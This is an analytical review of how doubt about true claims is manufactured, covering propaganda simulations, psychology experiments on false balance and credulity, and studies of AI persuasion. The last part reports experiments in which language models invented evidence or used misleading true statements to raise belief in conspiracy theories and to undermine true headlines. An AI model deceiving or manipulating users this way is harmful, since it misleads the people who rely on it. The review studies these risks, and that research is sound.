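1. Scientists choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half of the time, as everybody knows. Action B is slightly better, succeeding 55% of the time for example, but the scientists know only that it is either that much better than A or that much worse.
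2. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and those who favour A use A and learn nothing new. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. The run ends when they are all more than 99% sure of B or have all given up on it.
3. Policy makers do no research. Each of them listens to some of the scientists and updates by the same rule. They start out sceptical, with credences in B somewhere between 0 and 0.5.
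4. A propagandist sees every scientist's results, can write to every policy maker, and wants them to prefer A.

In selective sharing, the propagandist passes on every genuine result in which B succeeded less than half of the time, and no others. Nobody fakes or suppresses a study. Weatherall and colleagues averaged 1,000 runs for each setting, ignoring those in which the scientists themselves reached the wrong conclusion. In one setting, 20 scientists in a ring each shared results with two neighbours and ran 10 trials a round, and B succeeded 55% of the time. The scientists became almost certain that B was better, while the policy makers became convinced that it was worse.

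With these settings, B succeeds fewer than five times in about 26% of 10-trial studies by chance alone. Once all 20 scientists are testing B, they produce about five such studies a round. A typical study multiplies the odds on B by only 1.2, so hearing from ten scientists multiplies a policy maker's odds by about 7 each round. The propagandist picks the five studies that went against B, which are more one-sided than a typical study, and together they divide her odds by about 24. A policy maker who began 95% sure of B would typically fall below 80% in the second round and be 95% sure of the opposite by the sixth.

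Part of this is double counting, since she may hear of the same unlucky study from both the scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, because people do give repeated evidence more weight, and they found similar but weaker effects when they removed the double counting. In this example, by the same arithmetic, she would have to listen to about 16 of the 20 scientists before she drifted towards the truth, or to about 9 if she never counted a study twice.

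The propagandist fails when misleading results are rare. If B succeeds 70% of the time, only about 5% of 10-trial studies point the wrong way. Larger studies also make misleading results rarer. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 13% of 100-trial studies mislead, compared with fewer than 0.1% of 1,000-trial studies. Policy makers also do better when they consult more scientists. But enlarging the scientific community doesn't generally help them if they keep consulting the same number, because the extra scientists mostly supply the propagandist with more misleading results.

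A long scientific debate can help either side. If the evidence is so noisy that the propagandist is winning, each extra round moves policy makers further from the truth. If he is losing, they eventually reach the truth and he only slows them down, which may be enough for a company that wants delay.

In biased production, the propagandist runs his own experiments honestly but publishes only those that favour A. More money buys him more influence, and he should always spend it on the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the 450 or so in which B failed. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and leave him with nothing to publish. In the simulations, propagandists with only 50 trials misled policy makers when they split the trials into tiny studies, but not when they ran a few larger ones.

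Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better method when many scientists are working on a hard problem. It costs little, and since industry didn't produce the studies, critics can't dismiss them as industry science.

A third version of the model has no propagandist, and policy makers get all their information from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result on each side every round, repeating an old result if there is no new one. (US broadcasting rules required something like this on controversial subjects from 1949 to 1987.) Weatherall and colleagues tried communities of 6, 10 and 20 scientists, with 5 to 20 trials per study and B succeeding 55% to 70% of the time. This reporting never left policy makers better informed than two results picked at random, and often left them worse informed. These ideal reasoners still moved towards the truth,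 because the results in favour of B were stronger on average, but false balance made them move much more slowly. How real readers respond to it has to be tested by experiment.

The two propaganda methods have different natural limits. When the evidence is noisy enough, a stream of true results moves a rational person first to doubt and then to near certainty of something false. Doubt takes fewer results to produce here only because it comes first. Weatherall and colleagues think their results strengthen the case that the tobacco campaign caused delay, but a model like this can show only that the method could have done so. It leaves out other possible causes, such as policy makers' own addiction or money from tobacco companies.

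### Buying researchers and buying doubt

A company can also influence which results exist without asking any scientist to cheat. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing they would prevent heart attacks. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Some wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others, such as Joel Morganroth, measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the second group, and Morganroth had held the same views before he took their money. When one of the companies' researchers, Robert Winkle, noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs made patients more likely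 to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 researchers in which leaving patients untreated works 50% of the time and the drug works 45% of the time. Each researcher uses a slightly different method, and some methods overstate the drug's success rate. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates it by at least three percentage points. These researchers become more productive, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of productive colleagues. The funding made the community much less likely to settle on the right answer, even though every researcher updated honestly. A public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made things worse, because it often paid the same people again. Such a funder helped only if it ignored company-funded work.

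The effect disappears if everyone uses the same method. This fits the argument in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* (Beyermann, 2025) that drug approval rules restrain companies by limiting the variety of methods. The blog series *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* uses Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the idea that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. The model is a good counterexample, but it isn't evidence that doubt is easier to produce than belief, because industrial selection helped the companies by leading most of a profession to a false belief.

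Bramoullé and Orset (2018), in *Manufacturing doubt*, ask how much doubt a company should buy. In their model, citizens mistake the company's reports for independent science, and the government regulates as strictly as citizens want. Each report costs the same and divides citizens' odds that the product is harmful by the same factor. In an example from an earlier draft, Bramoullé and Orset (2015) find that the company should hold citizens' credence in harm at 0.3 until scientists' credence reaches 0.97. This gets more expensive as scientists become surer, because the reports need a combined likelihood ratio of 2.3 when scientists are at 0.5 and about 75 when they are at 0.97. Beyond that point the company stops buying reports altogether, and citizens' credence jumps from 0.3 to match the scientists'. Bramoullé and Orset liken this to the sudden reversals in industry's public positions on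 tobacco and climate change.

A credence of 0.3 is some way past doubt, towards disbelief. The company pushes credence that low because regulation in this model loosens a little with every fall in credence, so there is no threshold just below which it can stop. It stops short of certainty because the last steps would cost more than they save. A company that is watching its budget therefore still buys doubt rather than certainty, even without a threshold at 0.8.

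Under this model, a few reports may also have little effect on a citizen who is nearly certain. If each report halves the odds, the first lowers her confidence from 0.95 to 0.90, and the fifth lowers it from 0.54 to 0.37. A company that can afford only one or two reports would therefore have more effect on people who are already close to their threshold.

### Does doubt need a rival belief?

Comparing the evidence needed for doubt with the evidence needed for belief is suspect, because credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. When the citizen's credence that the solvent causes cancer falls from 0.95 to 0.8, her credence that it does not rises from 0.05 to 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, this single change has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, whether it is described as doubt that the solvent causes cancer or as belief that it does not.

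The doubter's advantage is that he doesn't have to argue for a specific alternative. Evidence for any other cause helps him, and he can argue for several that contradict each other. Someone who wants the citizen to believe specifically in heredity needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 396 to raise her credence in it from 0.01 to 0.8.

The rival explanations may even be true. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) discusses Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and weight. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, and the research was not necessarily bad. But a rational person who learns that one cause accounts for more of a problem will often conclude that another accounts for less. Someone who is sneezing, for example, becomes less sure that they have a cold when they hear that the pollen count is high. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025)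 describes something similar at Google, Facebook and Twitter, which funded or assisted research on labels that discourage users from sharing undesirable posts. Such research draws attention to users and away from product design.

Attacking a source also requires creating a new belief, that the source is unreliable, and this may take strong evidence. If the citizen is 99% sure that the health agency is sound, the owner needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 50 to bring her trust down to two thirds. He could have disputed the solvent finding directly with a ratio of 4.75. Attacking a trusted agency makes sense only if he wants to weaken many of its claims at once, or if people already half distrust it.

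### What if people discount the messenger?

The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model update perfectly on each study but never ask why somebody keeps sending them studies in which B fails. If they knew how the propagandist chose the studies, and how many he had to choose from, the studies he sent would be evidence against his case. Out of 20 studies, about five should be unfavourable if B is better, compared with about ten if it is worse. Receiving only five is roughly 15 times more probable if B is better, so a policy maker who understood the selection would become more confident that it is.

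In *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, Compte (2023) gets a similar result from a different model, in which people leave out weak evidence because they can't process everything. This filtering misleads less sophisticated agents, but not sophisticated ones who know how the evidence was filtered.

This is a serious objection, but it requires a lot of the audience. Few citizens know how many studies exist, and the tobacco companies took care to make their messengers look independent. A cruder rule, such as trusting people less when they disagree with you, has its own dangers. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes models in which agents revise both their trust in a source and their belief in the claim, and researchers have used such models to study polarisation. Weatherall and colleagues also warn that some reasonable-looking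 rules for handling unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

Doubt keeps its advantage even if the citizen discounts the owner's arguments, because she would discount arguments for a false belief equally. Suppose her suspicion cuts the likelihood ratio of each argument from 2 to 1.2. The owner then needs 9 arguments instead of 3 to make her doubt, and 33 instead of 9 to make her believe the opposite, so both numbers rise by about the same proportion. If he has time for only a dozen arguments, he can still make her doubt, but he can't make her believe the opposite.

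### What if the default is to act?

Uncertainty helps a factory owner only because the factory stays open while people make up their minds. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model, making a policy takes a fixed amount of time and staff. Destroying a policy maker's trust in a campaign group benefits the company only if that amount is large enough that she would do nothing without information.

Many decisions have the opposite default. A drug regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until the maker shows that it works, so a maker that only left the regulator unsure would have nothing to sell. This is probably why the heart-drug companies promoted a false belief, while doubt was enough for the tobacco companies, whose product was already on sale. Doubt about a new medicine would instead help a competitor, or anyone else who wanted to keep it from patients.

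People also argue about the default. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that those who gain most from inaction emphasise controversy among scientists and the need for more research. The call for more research works even when nobody disputes the existing findings. Suppose the citizen is 95% sure that the solvent is harmful. If the factory's owner persuades her that a town should close a factory only when it is at least 96% sure of the harm, she will stop supporting closure without changing her mind about the solvent.

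## Do people doubt true claims more readily than they accept false ones?

The psychological evidence is mixed. People are quick to conclude that experts disagree, and they reject a good deal of true news. But they also tend to accept what others tell them, and they sometimes keep reasoning from a false claim after hearing it corrected.

### False balance

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed each of 402 Americans the results of a poll of leading economists on one of four statements. The economists were divided on two of the statements and largely agreed on the other two. For example, 93% thought that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and only 2% disagreed. About half of the participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

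The comments made the economists seem much less united on the statements where nearly all of them agreed, but made little difference on the others. People who read the comments were also less inclined to say that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The effect was modest, with the comments explaining about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in perceived agreement. But it appeared even though participants had the exact percentages on the same screen and Koehler had told them that one comment came from each side.

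Selective sharing would fail against people who took into account how someone had chosen the evidence, but these participants apparently didn't, even when they knew how it had been chosen. Koehler cites an older experiment with a similar result. People who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard generalised to other guards, although they knew the interviewers had chosen him because he was unusually cruel.

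Koehler also ran three experiments with nearly 800 people, who estimated a film's overall score from a count of its good, mixed and bad reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect sizes, in Cohen's *d*, were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which required them to read it. Koehler suspects that false balance does more harm in real news stories, where a quotation attracts more attention than a background sentence about the consensus.

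Imundo and Rapp (2022) found similar results for climate change. In their three experiments, reading a contrarian's views lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed, even when they also read the consensus view. It made no difference whether the contrarian was an expert. A statement about the weight of the evidence, placed after the contrarian's arguments, removed this effect, which Koehler's percentages had not done.

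### Does the doubt reach the claim itself?

People can think that experts disagree about a claim and still believe it. Koehler studied what participants thought of the economists' opinions, but did not test whether the comments changed the participants' own opinions.

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans. Hearing about even a small minority of sceptical scientists made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, so people seem to assume that nearly all scientists agree until told otherwise. If so, the first dissenting scientist helps a campaign more than any later one does.

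*“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes* reported a larger experiment, which found a much smaller effect. The 2,600 American participants read a mock article about a scientific dispute on a subject such as dietary salt or dark matter. The split between the scientists ranged from 100–0 to 0–100 in 13 steps, with about 200 people for each. The split had a small effect on how much people thought the scientists agreed, and an even smaller one on what they thought about the subject. Responses to full consensus and near-consensus also didn't differ greatly, which is hard to reconcile with Aklin and Urpelainen's result.

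Studies of climate change and vaccines also suggest that when people are led to doubt that experts agree, only part of that doubt carries over to the claim itself. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, false balance lowered perceived consensus more than any other climate attitude. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* reports that people who thought scientists agreed were more supportive of vaccines, but its experiments gave no evidence that one caused the other.

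The damage is clearer when the dissenter gives reasons. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, had 887 people, mostly students, read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine for it. They then watched a mock television debate in which a denier questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. Their attitudes to the vaccine worsened, and they became less willing to have it. Seating five advocates against one denier, instead of three against three, didn't help, but a direct rebuttal did. People seem to pay more attention to what a dissenter says than to how many others agree with him.

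### Judging true and false news

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles on experiments in which people rated the accuracy of real news stories, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. The experiments involved 194,438 people in 40 countries. On the whole, people rated true stories as much more accurate than false ones (*d* = 1.12).

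Pfänder and Altay measured how far people's ratings of true and false stories fell from the right answer. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), true stories averaged about 0.60 and false ones about 0.36, so people were off by about 0.40 on true stories and 0.36 on false ones. After weighting the studies, the lean towards scepticism was 0.32, which is small. In the studies with data on individuals, 59% of people leaned towards scepticism and 35% towards credulity.

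The lean also varied with how researchers asked the question. It was about 0.5 in studies with a four-point scale and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale. It was 0.23 for plain headlines and 0.56 for headlines shown with a picture and an opening sentence, as on Facebook. These comparisons are between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Still, if the lean were a deep feature of human judgment, it should not nearly disappear when the scale has seven points instead of four.

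Rejecting a true story is also different from giving up a true belief. Someone who rates an unfamiliar headline as probably false may never have believed it. A doubt campaign often has to lower people's existing confidence in a claim, and the meta-analysis did not test that.

### Believing by default

Research on lying suggests instead that people tend to believe what they are told. Levine (2014) argues in *Truth-Default Theory* that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie. This habit usually serves them well because most of what they hear is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which people judged whether a speaker was lying. Participants recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

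In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) argued that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. Their participants read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", and learned a moment later whether each was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them at that moment, participants later remembered more of the false definitions as true, but not more of the true ones as false.

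The result may depend on using statements that tell people little if they are false. For example, learning that a man does not own a television tells people more about him than learning that he does not walk barefoot to work. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) found that distraction made people accept false statements like "he walks barefoot to work" but not ones like "he owns a television". So people can store a denial directly if it is informative.

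Pfänder and Altay suggest that news might differ from conversation because people may not start by presuming that a headline is honest. Trust in journalists is low in most countries, and people trust what they see on social media even less.

However, people's habit of believing what they hear (the truth default) helps whoever is speaking, so a doubt campaign can benefit from it as much as a campaign for a false belief. Someone who accepts the statement "Scientists still disagree about this" by default may end up doubting a true claim.

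### What a correction leaves behind

Doubt might also be hard to produce because of the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a claim in their reasoning after learning that it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers accepted the correction but still mentioned the paint or the gas when they explained the fire. They did so less often if the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. This fits Panzer's view that smokers needed an alternative theory.

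On average, though, a falsehood has little influence after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a correlation of 0.05 between having read the corrected claim and later judgments, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1. The corrections undid most of the falsehoods' effect. The remaining influence can also help a campaigner. If someone accuses a climate scientist of fraud and an inquiry clears him, some people may still trust him a little less.

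### Stubborn or gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than psychologists and politicians suppose. He reasons that communication would never have evolved if listeners believed everything, because speakers would have exploited them. People therefore check what they hear against what they already think, and ask whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. When they get it wrong, they are more often too stubborn than too gullible. Experiments on advice support this, since people typically give their own first guess more weight than an equally good adviser's.

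If Mercier is right, people more often reject good information than accept bad information. This is likely even if people have no bias towards scepticism, because most news is true. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 stories, 50 of them false, and misjudges four in ten of each kind. The reader will believe 20 false stories and reject 380 true ones. Pfänder and Altay make the same point without the numbers, and conclude that helping people accept true news has more to offer than helping them reject false news.

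The best evidence against this view comes from a limitation that Pfänder and Altay acknowledge. Nearly all the experiments took their false stories from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, whose staff probably pick claims that already look suspicious. For three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had participants and fact-checkers (or, in one case, the researchers) judge them soon afterwards. Participants in these studies were worse at telling true from false, and they erred towards believing false stories. All 10,170 of them were American, and three papers are not enough to overturn the findings of 64 others. But a skilled propagandist would avoid falsehoods that people recognise at once, so these three may be the better guide to how people would respond to him.

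The stubbornness Mercier describes makes people keep the views they already have, so it makes doubt easier only for those who have not yet accepted the true claim. A stubborn person who already believes that smoking kills will resist the tobacco company as firmly as a stubborn sceptic resists the doctor.

People aren't completely stubborn either. Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for backlash, in which unwelcome evidence strengthens the view it contradicts, and found it much rarer than researchers commonly suppose, even under conditions that should have favoured it. This is encouraging for anyone with good evidence, but also for propagandists with cherry-picked evidence.

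### When doubt comes more easily

These findings are easier to reconcile if people have no general tendency to doubt or to believe, and which they do more readily depends on what they already think of the claim and its source.

Schmid and colleagues' participants had never heard of dysomeria, so they had only a short text to weigh against the denier's arguments. They would probably have been just as easy to persuade of a falsehood about the disease. Similarly, when the tobacco companies began in 1954, most people were hearing the evidence against smoking for the first time, and ordinary caution about new claims helped the companies. Most people have now heard for decades that smoking kills, so the same caution would work against a company that denied it.

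Political identity matters too. Pfänder and Altay found no clear lean in either direction when a story suited the reader's party, but a sceptical lean of 0.58 when it suited the other one. Readers were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases. They simply marked down everything from the other side. So a Republican who reads that a Republican policy has failed is inclined to doubt it whether or not it is true, and a campaign that offers him a reason to doubt it has little work to do. (Some people are better judges than others: a meta-analysis of 31 American experiments, described in Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?*, found that older adults, Democrats and people who think more analytically were better at telling true news from false.)

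A critic's expertise affects how much doubt they create, but less than one might hope. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave three groups of about 105 to 110 people 16 short articles each. In every article, a scientist announced a finding and another person called such findings "debatable". People trusted the scientist and believed the finding more when the critic worked outside the relevant field. In the student group, the effect on trust was *d* = 0.39.

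The critic's interests mattered less. Half of the articles gave the critic a motive to object, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills when the finding was about losing weight. The students discounted the criticism slightly because of this, but the other two groups largely ignored the motive. On Levine's account, a motive to mislead is one of the things that should trigger suspicion, and these articles stated it openly. With readers like these, tobacco companies might have been able to disclose that they paid their scientists and still cast doubt on the research, at least in a short article.

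Imundo and Rapp found that the contrarian's expertise made no difference, which seems to contradict Van Antwerpen and colleagues. The choice of topics may explain the conflicting results. Van Antwerpen and colleagues used neutral findings that few people had heard of, such as how high a bird called the northern black swift flies on moonlit nights. Readers who know nothing about swifts have to rely on job titles, while most people already have some idea of what climate scientists think.

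### Lower belief and lower certainty

Few of these experiments distinguish between two effects a campaign might have: lowering the probability people assign to a claim, and making them less sure of that probability without changing it. Two smokers could both put the probability that cigarettes cause cancer at 0.9, one after reading the Surgeon General's report and the other after overhearing a remark on a bus. The same objection would probably lower the second smoker's estimate much more. This lack of certainty is close to what Moon means by doubt.

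In Koehler's third film experiment, reading opposed reviews lowered perceived agreement among the critics by about 1.1 standard deviations. It lowered people's certainty about how good the films were by only a third of a standard deviation, a drop that could have been chance. So people can see a lot of disagreement among critics and remain nearly as confident in their own judgment of the films.

Certainty may matter more when people decide whether to act. In *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions about scientific agreement* (2011), Ding, Maibach and colleagues found that Americans who thought scientists disagreed about global warming were less certain that it was happening and less supportive of policies against it. Many of those who felt less certain could still have believed in warming. The study is a survey, so some people may have disliked the policies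 first and then decided that scientists disagreed.

The meta-analysis of news judgments also mixes hesitation with disbelief. On its four-point scale, a reader who calls a true story "somewhat accurate" is right but scores lower than one who calls it "very accurate". Pfänder and Altay found that the sceptical lean came partly from this hesitation and partly from people rating true stories as inaccurate. Hesitation is harmless when the headline is about a celebrity, but it could be all a tobacco company needs to keep a customer who would quit only if he were sure that smoking was harmful.

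## What do experiments show about AI weakening true beliefs?

Most of the psychological experiments gave every participant the same article or video. A chatbot can respond to each person's reasons, which might help it weaken true beliefs, create false ones, or do both equally well. To find out, researchers have to test four cases, with the AI arguing for or against a claim that is either true or false. A doubt campaign needs an AI that can argue against a true claim, and the natural comparison is an AI that argues for a false one.

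Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (first released as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*), tested AI arguing for and against false claims, but not true ones. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested AI arguing for and against both true and false claims, but with short messages from an old model. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* both used quiz questions with two possible answers. An argument for the wrong answer to such a question is also an argument against the right one, so these two studies can't separate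 doubt about the right answer from belief in the wrong one.

### Conspiracy theories that people half believed

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They then used a model to try to convince each person that the theory was either true, which they call bunking, or false, which they call debunking. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

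In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards and told it that it could invent evidence. Average belief in the theories started at 55. It fell by 12.1 points after debunking and rose by 13.6 after bunking (arguing for the theories). The difference in size between the two effects could easily have been due to chance.

Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who talked to the debunking AI, compared with 7% of those who talked to the bunking AI. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when beliefs change a lot. But part of the difference may come from the 100-point scale. The average starting belief was 55, so there were probably more people who started above 60 and couldn't go up by 40 points than people who started below 40 and couldn't go down by 40. By Bayes' rule, it also takes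 stronger evidence to go from 55 to 95 (a likelihood ratio of about 16) than from 55 to 15 (about 7).

It is less clear which AI people preferred. In the first experiment, they rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10). Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. Ratings in the second experiment were similar. But when the researchers pooled all the conversations from the four experiments in which the model had followed its instructions, people rated the debunking AI higher, by 0.23 standard deviations. The models in the first two experiments nearly always followed instructions, so the pattern must have reversed in the later ones. People apparently have no consistent preference for or against an AI that misleads them.

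A correction reversed the new beliefs. Immediately after bunking, participants learned that the AI might have lied, and a second chatbot with the full transcript rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for this and the participant's confidence rose to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction. Few people who encounter a real campaign would get a correction within minutes from a source with a full record of what they had heard. A campaign that used only accurate statements would also give the second chatbot fewer falsehoods to rebut.

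### Is promoting a conspiracy theory a kind of doubt?

Arguing for a conspiracy theory also means arguing against the accepted account. In that sense, Costello and colleagues tested whether AI can weaken true beliefs. An automated fact-check supports this interpretation, since it rated 91% of the participants' theories false and only 2% true.

But these participants started out leaning slightly away from the true account, so the experiment shows doubt growing in people who already had plenty. It doesn't show whether an AI could do the same to someone who firmly believes the truth, such as a smoker who is 90% sure that cigarettes cause cancer. The bunking AI also offered a rival story, which a pure doubt campaign doesn't do. Bunking is therefore closer to the alternative theories that Panzer wanted the tobacco companies to supply than to the doubt they had been creating.

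Because nearly all the theories were false, the AI that argued against them was usually also arguing for the truth. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of truth from any advantage of arguing against a claim rather than for one. Even the near tie could result from two effects that cancel out. Arguing against a claim might be easier, while invented evidence made up the difference for the AI arguing for the theories. Costello and colleagues leave the most relevant case, sowing doubt in people who reject a conspiracy theory, to future work.

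If we assume that people follow Bayes' rule, we can estimate how the same conversations would affect a confident person. A fall from 55 to 43 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and a rise from 55 to 69 to one of about 1.8. Evidence that strong would lower a credence of 0.95 only to about 0.92. The citizen who was 95% sure about the solvent in her water would still support closing the factory, and it would take three such conversations to lower her credence to 0.8, her threshold for supporting the closure.

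### Misleading people with accurate statements

In the second experiment, with 814 people, the researchers used GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards, which made almost no difference. When told to argue for the theories, the model did so in 97% of the conversations. Arguing for the theories raised belief by 11.9 points, while debunking them lowered it by 12.9.

The third experiment, with 818 people, added a truth constraint, an instruction or training that makes a model argue only with accurate statements. Here it was a sentence in the model's instructions. Debunking still lowered belief, by 11.0 points, but bunking now raised it by only 4.6.

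The constraint weakened bunking partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations. In these conversations, it often began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only about 64% as large as without the constraint. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop in persuasion largely to the conversations in which the model did not comply, but by these figures weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of it.

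Most of what the constrained model told people was accurate. The automated fact-checker rated 6% of the claims made for the theories as false in the third experiment, compared with 23% in the second. Yet the model still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. This is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model could pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Even in the first two experiments, bunking hardly depended on false claims. It raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, almost as much as in the rest.

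Tobacco and oil companies relied heavily on paltering (misleading people with true statements), so a truth constraint may do less against doubt than it did against conspiracy theories. An AI defending a false theory soon runs out of good facts, but one trying to weaken a true claim can often find real anomalies, small studies that found no effect, and scientists' own remarks about what they don't yet know. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model uses the same materials. The AI also has less reason to refuse, because someone who asks for a study's weaknesses has not asked it to lie. The third experiment included no true claims, so it can't show how well the constraint would protect them.

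### Newer models and public posts

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four models then among the most advanced. The researchers again told the models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for the theories and lowered it by 17.1 when it argued against them. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points and lowered it by 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. These effects are mostly much larger than GPT-4o's, and the models wrote about twice as much per conversation.

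Claude raised belief in the theories the most, even though it made the smallest share of false claims. The fact-checker rated 41% of its claims for the theories as false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results and those on paltering suggest that lies are not essential to bunking.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, complied in only 21% of conversations when told to promote a conspiracy theory. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build something like a truth constraint into a model. But the experiment did not include requests to raise questions about a sound study, which are harder for a model to identify as harmful than requests to promote a conspiracy theory.

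Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Bunking had far less effect. Claude and Grok each increased the share who would publish a supporting post by about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation.

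It is unclear whether this caution would help or hinder a doubt campaign. People might hesitate to question an established finding in public, just as they hesitated to endorse a conspiracy theory. But the campaign could gain even if nobody posted its arguments, because people who had begun to doubt a true claim might stop repeating it, as many participants stopped supporting false claims after debunking.

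### True and false headlines

Danry and colleagues come closer to testing doubt because they used true headlines as well as false ones. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an honest or deceptive AI verdict on whether each headline was true, and could change their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also read a short explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The table gives the average final ratings, calculated from the regression in the paper's appendix.

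| Headline | Honest verdict | Deceptive verdict | Honest verdict with explanation | Deceptive verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.62 | 2.61 | 3.77 | 2.36 |
| False | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1.61 | 2.64 |

Compared with an honest verdict, a deceptive verdict lowered ratings of true headlines by 1.01 points and raised ratings of false ones by 0.71. Adding an explanation lowered ratings of true headlines by another 0.40 and raised ratings of false ones by another 0.32, for total effects of −1.41 and +1.03. The paper gives the effects on true headlines as −1.72 for verdicts and −0.72 for explanations, which makes doubt look more than twice as easy to produce as false belief, but each of those figures is the difference between the effects on true and false headlines.

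Deceptive explanations still lowered belief in true headlines noticeably more than they raised belief in false ones, even though belief in true headlines had less room to move. With honest explanations, it was 2.77 points above the bottom of the scale, while belief in false headlines was 3.39 points below the top. But belief in true headlines was closer to the middle, where the same evidence changes a belief the most. If we treat the scale as a rough measure of credence, deceptive explanations took true headlines from 0.69 to 0.34 and false ones from 0.15 to 0.41. The likelihood ratios are nearly equal, at 4.4 and 3.9.

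Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, and the gap was larger. Deceptive explanations lowered ratings of true statements by 1.65 points and raised ratings of false ones by 1.20, giving likelihood ratios of about 5.8 and 3.5. So the explanations may have been somewhat better at creating doubt than false belief, although the regression doesn't show whether a gap of this size could be due to chance.

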